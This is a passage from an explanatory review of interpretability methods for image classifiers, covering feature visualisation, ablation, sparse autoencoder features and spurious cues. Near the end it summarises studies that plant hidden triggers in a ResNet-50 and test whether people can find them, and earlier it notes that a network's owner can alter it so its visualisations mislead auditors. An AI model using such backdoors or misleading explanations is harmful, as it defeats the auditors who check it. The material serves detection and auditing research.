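The four general-purpose networks scored below ViT-B, which is the same size. Performance on other tasks did not explain the gap, but networks whose features were active in small, compact areas tended to score higher. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six networks. The features and pictures all came from ImageNet, which may favour networks trained as classifiers. Some of the difficulty may also come from the autoencoders.

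### Do generated images pass through the network like photographs?

A generated image may be a poor guide to how a network responds to photographs because the network processes the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the class units of InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. At each layer, they compared the activations for a generated image of a class, such as cats, with those for photographs of the same class. They used rank correlation, which measures whether the same units are relatively active in both. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0.

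The generated images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. A generated image of a cat therefore produced activations about as different from those for a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since generated images often have strange colours and textures. Differences matter more in the middle layers, where channels respond to parts of objects. If a generated cat doesn't activate the channels that real cats do, it can't show how those channels contribute to recognising a cat. VITAL is aimed at much the same problem. The experiment used one visualisation method and only class units, so we don't know how well images for a middle channel would do.

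Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what the most and least activating images can guarantee. Suppose two units each read two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with brightness from 0 to 1:

- Unit A outputs 9*x*₁ + *x*₂.
- Unit B outputs *x*₁ + 9*x*₂.

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 10 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, A outputs 9 and B outputs 1, a difference nobody could predict from the visualisations.

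The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of using these two images and their activations can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum. No such method can even guarantee to identify whether an activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight-line function of one input, and limited guarantees are possible for functions known to change slowly.

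These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that visualisations usually fail, and people did score well above chance in the easier tests. The proof also assumes that the viewer has only the two extreme images and their activations, whereas nine varied images with photographs beside them contain more information.

Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations. For other uses, they recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

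### Choosing typical neighbours instead of the closest ones

Researchers can test neighbours with people too, usually by asking them whether a prediction is right. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, gave 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. Participants saw a digit with three training pictures from the class the network had predicted, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong.

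One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other saw pictures chosen for resembling the predicted class. To choose these, the researchers built a prototype of each class by taking the median value of every pixel across its training pictures. They identified the regions that mattered most to the network's predictions and selected the pictures closest to the prototype in those regions.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical neighbours |
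|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5, higher = seems more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per digit | 15.68 s | 12.93 s |
| Average distance from the query | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the class prototype | 5.55 | 4.14 |

Typical neighbours made errors easier to spot without making people doubt correct predictions, and they saved almost 3 seconds per digit. This is probably because a misread digit often resembles unusual members of the wrong class. Its nearest neighbours are then those unusual members, which make the mistake look reasonable, whereas typical members make the mismatch visible. However, participants did not find the typical neighbours more helpful or trust the system more.

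The drawback is that the pictures no longer show what the network treats as most similar to the query. In the published formula, the query affects the ranking only through its predicted class, so two very different digits with the same prediction could receive the same three examples. Such examples help people check a label but are much less useful for finding out why the network made a mistake, or whether an odd or mislabelled training picture lies nearby. The benefit may also be smaller for familiar objects, since most people already know what a typical leopard looks like.

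None of these experiments tested two-dimensional maps. Görgün and colleagues published a t-SNE map on which VITAL's images fall inside the clusters for five dog breeds, but their participants judged only the images. A comparable test could show people a map and ask them which of two pictures is closer to a third in the full activation space.

### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop programs to predict how well people will understand a unit. Units with one compact peak of activation were not reliably easier to understand, and neither were units that are rarely active. The result for compact peaks contrasts with the later finding that compact features help, but that finding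 compares whole networks and uses autoencoder features instead of units.

A later measure by Zimmermann and others replaces the participant with a program that calculates how similar pictures look. According to Colin and colleagues, the measure's scores correlate with people's results. Differences in score between networks come mostly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, so a network's average may not reflect how interpretable its typical unit is.

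Scores for generated images only partly match people's results. Fel and colleagues showed MACO's images to six other classifiers, which recognised 82% to 97% of those made from a ResNet and 48% to 84% of those made from a vision transformer. People also found the transformer harder. But the researchers warn that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well.

For class units, VITAL's automatic test with CLIP ranked the methods in much the same order as people did. The gaps between methods were much larger in the CLIP test, but their sizes can't be compared directly because that test involved picking the right class out of many, while people had an easier choice.

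Another score compares a unit's responses to generated images with its responses to the 50 photographs that activate it most. On 90 inner units, VITAL again scored highest, at 0.56, but the older frequency-based method scored higher than MACO (0.31 against 0.26). People, however, did better with MACO than with the older method in both experiments that compared them, although MACO's lead for inner units in the smaller experiment would be only two answers.

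Automatic descriptions of units are also hard to check where people disagree. In the scene-trained AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, raters agreed on a description for most units in conv5 but for only 49% in conv2, so the remaining conv2 units had no agreed human description to compare with the automatic label.

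## Does a feature found in a deep layer affect the classification?

A unit can respond consistently to faces and still have little or no effect on the class scores. The next layer may give it weights close to zero, or other units may supply the same information. Researchers test whether a classifier uses a unit by calculating its effect from the weights, or by changing its activation and measuring how the output changes.

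### Contributions to a logit

Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, plus a constant. The contribution of a unit in that layer can therefore be calculated directly, by multiplying its activation by its weight for the class.

| Unit | Activation | Weight for "leopard" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The logit is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Removing unit 1 lowers it to 0, while removing unit 2, the most active of the three, raises it to 3. The effects add up, so removing both gives a logit of 1.

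The label depends on the differences between logits, so a unit can contribute a lot to one logit without affecting the label. If unit 1 also adds 2 to the logit for "jaguar", removing it lowers both logits by 2 and leaves their order unchanged. Comparing a unit's contributions to the top class and the runner-up class is therefore more useful than looking at the top class alone.

The calculation also uses zero as the baseline activation for each unit. If unit 1 has an average activation of 3 over all pictures, its activation for this picture is only 1 above average, and it raises the logit by only 0.5 compared with a typical picture.

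### Why the calculation fails in earlier layers

In earlier layers, a unit's effect depends on how later units respond to a change in its activation. Suppose two units both have an activation of 4, and a later part of the network combines them in one of three ways.

| Later computation | Output | Drop without unit 1 | Drop without unit 2 | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
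| The larger of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the output. In the third row, each unit seems to account for the whole output. A deep network combines thousands of such steps, so researchers usually alter the network, run it and measure the result. Setting a unit to zero or another fixed value in this way is called ablation.

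### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for leopards and 2 for everything else scores 0.5.

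They then set one unit at a time to zero (the whole feature map in a convolutional layer) and measured how much the network's loss on test pictures rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

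Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or generating images that maximise the activation of single units, may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and note that the result may not extend to units that detect features such as stripes or wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance hides large losses in individual classes. They removed a conv5 unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, even a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by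 less than 0.14 points.

Removing a single unit from conv5 lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. Taking the worst of 365 classes will pick up some chance variation, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected classes by less than removing single units did.

The two studies are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. What a unit responds to also partly predicted which class would be worst affected. A simple classifier that used the unit's match with labelled concepts picked the right class for 38.7% of units in networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

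### Removing the units behind one class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, started from a class and looked for the units it depended on. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene and removed the 512 units in its last convolutional layer one at a time. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

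They then removed groups of units. The middle column below shows how accurately the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes. The two groups are weighted equally, so a network that never classified an image as a ski resort would score 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
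| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on different ones, so the ranking did not fit chance variation in the test pictures.

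Removing these units was certain to do some damage, because the researchers chose them for that effect. The more informative findings are that removing so few had this effect, and that the most important units detected things people associate with ski resorts. The units that mattered to many classes also matched human concepts better than those that mattered to one class or none.

Ablation shows what a trained network uses, but a network trained differently might not need the same units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised class selectivity during training. Networks could do without selectivity, and in some cases it impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selective units are important for learning during the first passes through the training data,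 so a unit might matter early in training and much less by the end.

### Problems with ablation

Zero may be an unnatural value for a unit, in which case the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary pictures. The unit's average activation can be used instead, but Morcos and colleagues found that this did significantly more damage than zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because units followed by a ReLU are often at zero anyway. For example, a unit that outputs 10 for one picture in ten and 0 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never produces. Zero has no such special status in the patch vectors of a vision transformer, whose entries can be negative.

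Other units can also compensate for the missing one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that this redundancy can make the results of removing single units misleading. Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the conv5 channels while training an AlexNet. Removing one conv5 unit from the finished network then did much less damage to any class, because the information was spread over many units, while single units in conv4 became more important. A unit may therefore have a small effect because other units carry the same information, even if the classification depends on that information.

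Removing groups of units reduces this problem. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the conv5 unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, that accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. But there are too many possible groups to test them all, and a step-by-step search can miss two units that matter only together, like those in the second row of the earlier example.

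### Changing learned features

The same problems affect the features of sparse autoencoders. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last feature maps of a ConvNeXt that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma picked eight features for parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 places in the test pictures that activated it most, and compared zeroing the feature across the whole picture with blurring the area around its strongest response.

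| Change | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected feature set to zero | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero | 0.000 | 0% |
| Area around the feature's response blurred | 4.503 | 22% |
| Random area of the same picture blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The features therefore marked areas that mattered to the classification, but none was decisive on its own. Blurring an area disturbs every feature there, so it should have a much larger effect than removing one feature. The classifier may also spread the evidence for landing gear over several features, which could be tested by removing them all together. The results cover only eight hand-picked features, so they may not be typical.

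The location where a feature is active can also be misleading. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features of a CLIP vision transformer back to the patches that caused them to activate, which were often not the patches where the features were active. One feature appeared to detect an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose. Inserting the traced patches restored the features' activations more effectively than inserting the patches where they were most active.

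#### Does the effect survive retraining?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can change its features, so the effect of removing a feature may change too. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in November 2026 on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders from different random seeds in each of three settings and paired features whose directions were most alike. If removing a feature changes the network's output by δ, and removing its partner changes it by δ′, the error is

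Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²,

summed over many pictures. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size would only just pass.

In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller autoencoder. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions. Two features with similar directions could still fail, because they can be active on different patches. Even a pair that made similar changes at its own layer could have different effects later. For one such pair, the error was 0.178 at the layer where Li removed the features and 0.451 at the output.

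These experiments measured changes in a network's final vectors, not in class scores. A failed pair shows only that the original feature's effect depended on which autoencoder had found it, so the feature may still have had an effect.

#### Turning a changed feature into a picture or a description

A changed prediction shows that a feature matters but not what it represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, a study from November 2026, address this by making the change visible. They multiply a feature's activation *z* by a chosen number γ and add only the resulting difference to the patch vector *h*:

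*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1)*z w*,

where *w* is the feature's direction. If γ is 0, the feature disappears, and if γ is 2, its activation doubles. Adding only the difference keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. The altered vectors pass through the rest of the network, and a separate decoder turns them into a picture.

Photographs of birds with pale tail feathers activated one feature, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to the bird being in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it was responding to the colour.

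To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model the evidence for a feature and asked which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. On bird pictures with DINOv3, the language model's accuracy was 73.0% when it was given strongly and weakly activating examples, and 74.8% when it was also given the altered pictures. Adding the altered pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, and lowered it slightly in the eighth.

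The gains are small, and the decoder may add details of its own, as in feature inversion. The changes were also imprecise. Patch features moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, and class-token features, which the researchers changed through combinations of patch features, did so 87.0% of the time.

Ferrando and colleagues (March 2026) add a feature to a blank picture and have a language model describe the feature. These descriptions never named an animal for a background feature, whereas explanations based on the pictures that activate a feature most strongly sometimes did. The sample of 300 features exaggerates how often that mistake occurs.

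The descriptions were less accurate in another test. An image generator made a picture from each description, and the researchers calculated how often that picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the vision part of Gemma 3, a model that handles pictures and text, the figure was 67.5% with the blank picture and 79.1% with top pictures and heatmaps. Combining the two methods raised it to 83.8%, but most of the confusion between backgrounds and animals returned. Random directions scored much lower, so the descriptions depended on the feature.

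Neither study tested whether the features affect an image classifier's labels. Testing this would require changing the features and measuring the logits.

### Can people discover that a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue?

A classifier can be accurate for the wrong reason. For example, one network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose such cues. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted three cues in the training pictures of one class: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

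They first checked that each network used its cue by adding the cue to pictures from other classes. A network counted as reliant if this changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Then 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible irrelevant cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

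| Explanation shown | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept directions (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made uninformed people somewhat more cautious, but no method led them to reject the reliant network conclusively. Only TCAV led informed people to do so. This fits how TCAV works, since someone has to choose the tag as a concept before the method can test for it. In separate tests without people, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but performed poorly on the blurred background.

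Heatmaps can also highlight features that the network doesn't use. On hand X-rays, the researchers compared heatmaps from guided backpropagation with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.61 for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown cues. A program might therefore detect signs of a cue that people miss, but someone would still have to work out what the cue is.

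#### Planted triggers

Generated images could reveal a cue that is missing from the user's pictures. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. The triggers were small patches, styles applied to the whole picture, and everyday objects. For example, the network learned to label some pictures containing a fork as a cicada.

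The researchers showed 1,000 people images from nine methods, or from all nine together, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people succeed more than half of the time, and none worked for styles. Frequency-based feature visualisation was among the least useful methods. The best ones searched for patches that would make the network give the wrong label, much like the baseball pasted onto a whale.

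Images for units in the penultimate layer were less helpful than images for the class unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several units together, and that many of the units shown had little to do with it. Their selection method may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary validation pictures and kept the ten units that raised the class's logit most. This could miss a unit that only the trigger activates, because its activation on ordinary pictures is zero and doubling it has no effect.

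Results improved in a follow-up contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). One entry beat the previous record of 49%, and two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these two trained an image generator to produce misleading patches. The other used CLIP to turn words into concept directions and measured how strongly each direction affected the class. Style triggers were still hard to identify.

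The entrants knew before they searched that the network contained secret triggers and that these were everyday objects. Both successful entries also compared the altered network with a normal one, which someone checking an ordinary classifier may not have. The 2023 study adds that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so cues that a classifier picks up by accident may be harder to find.
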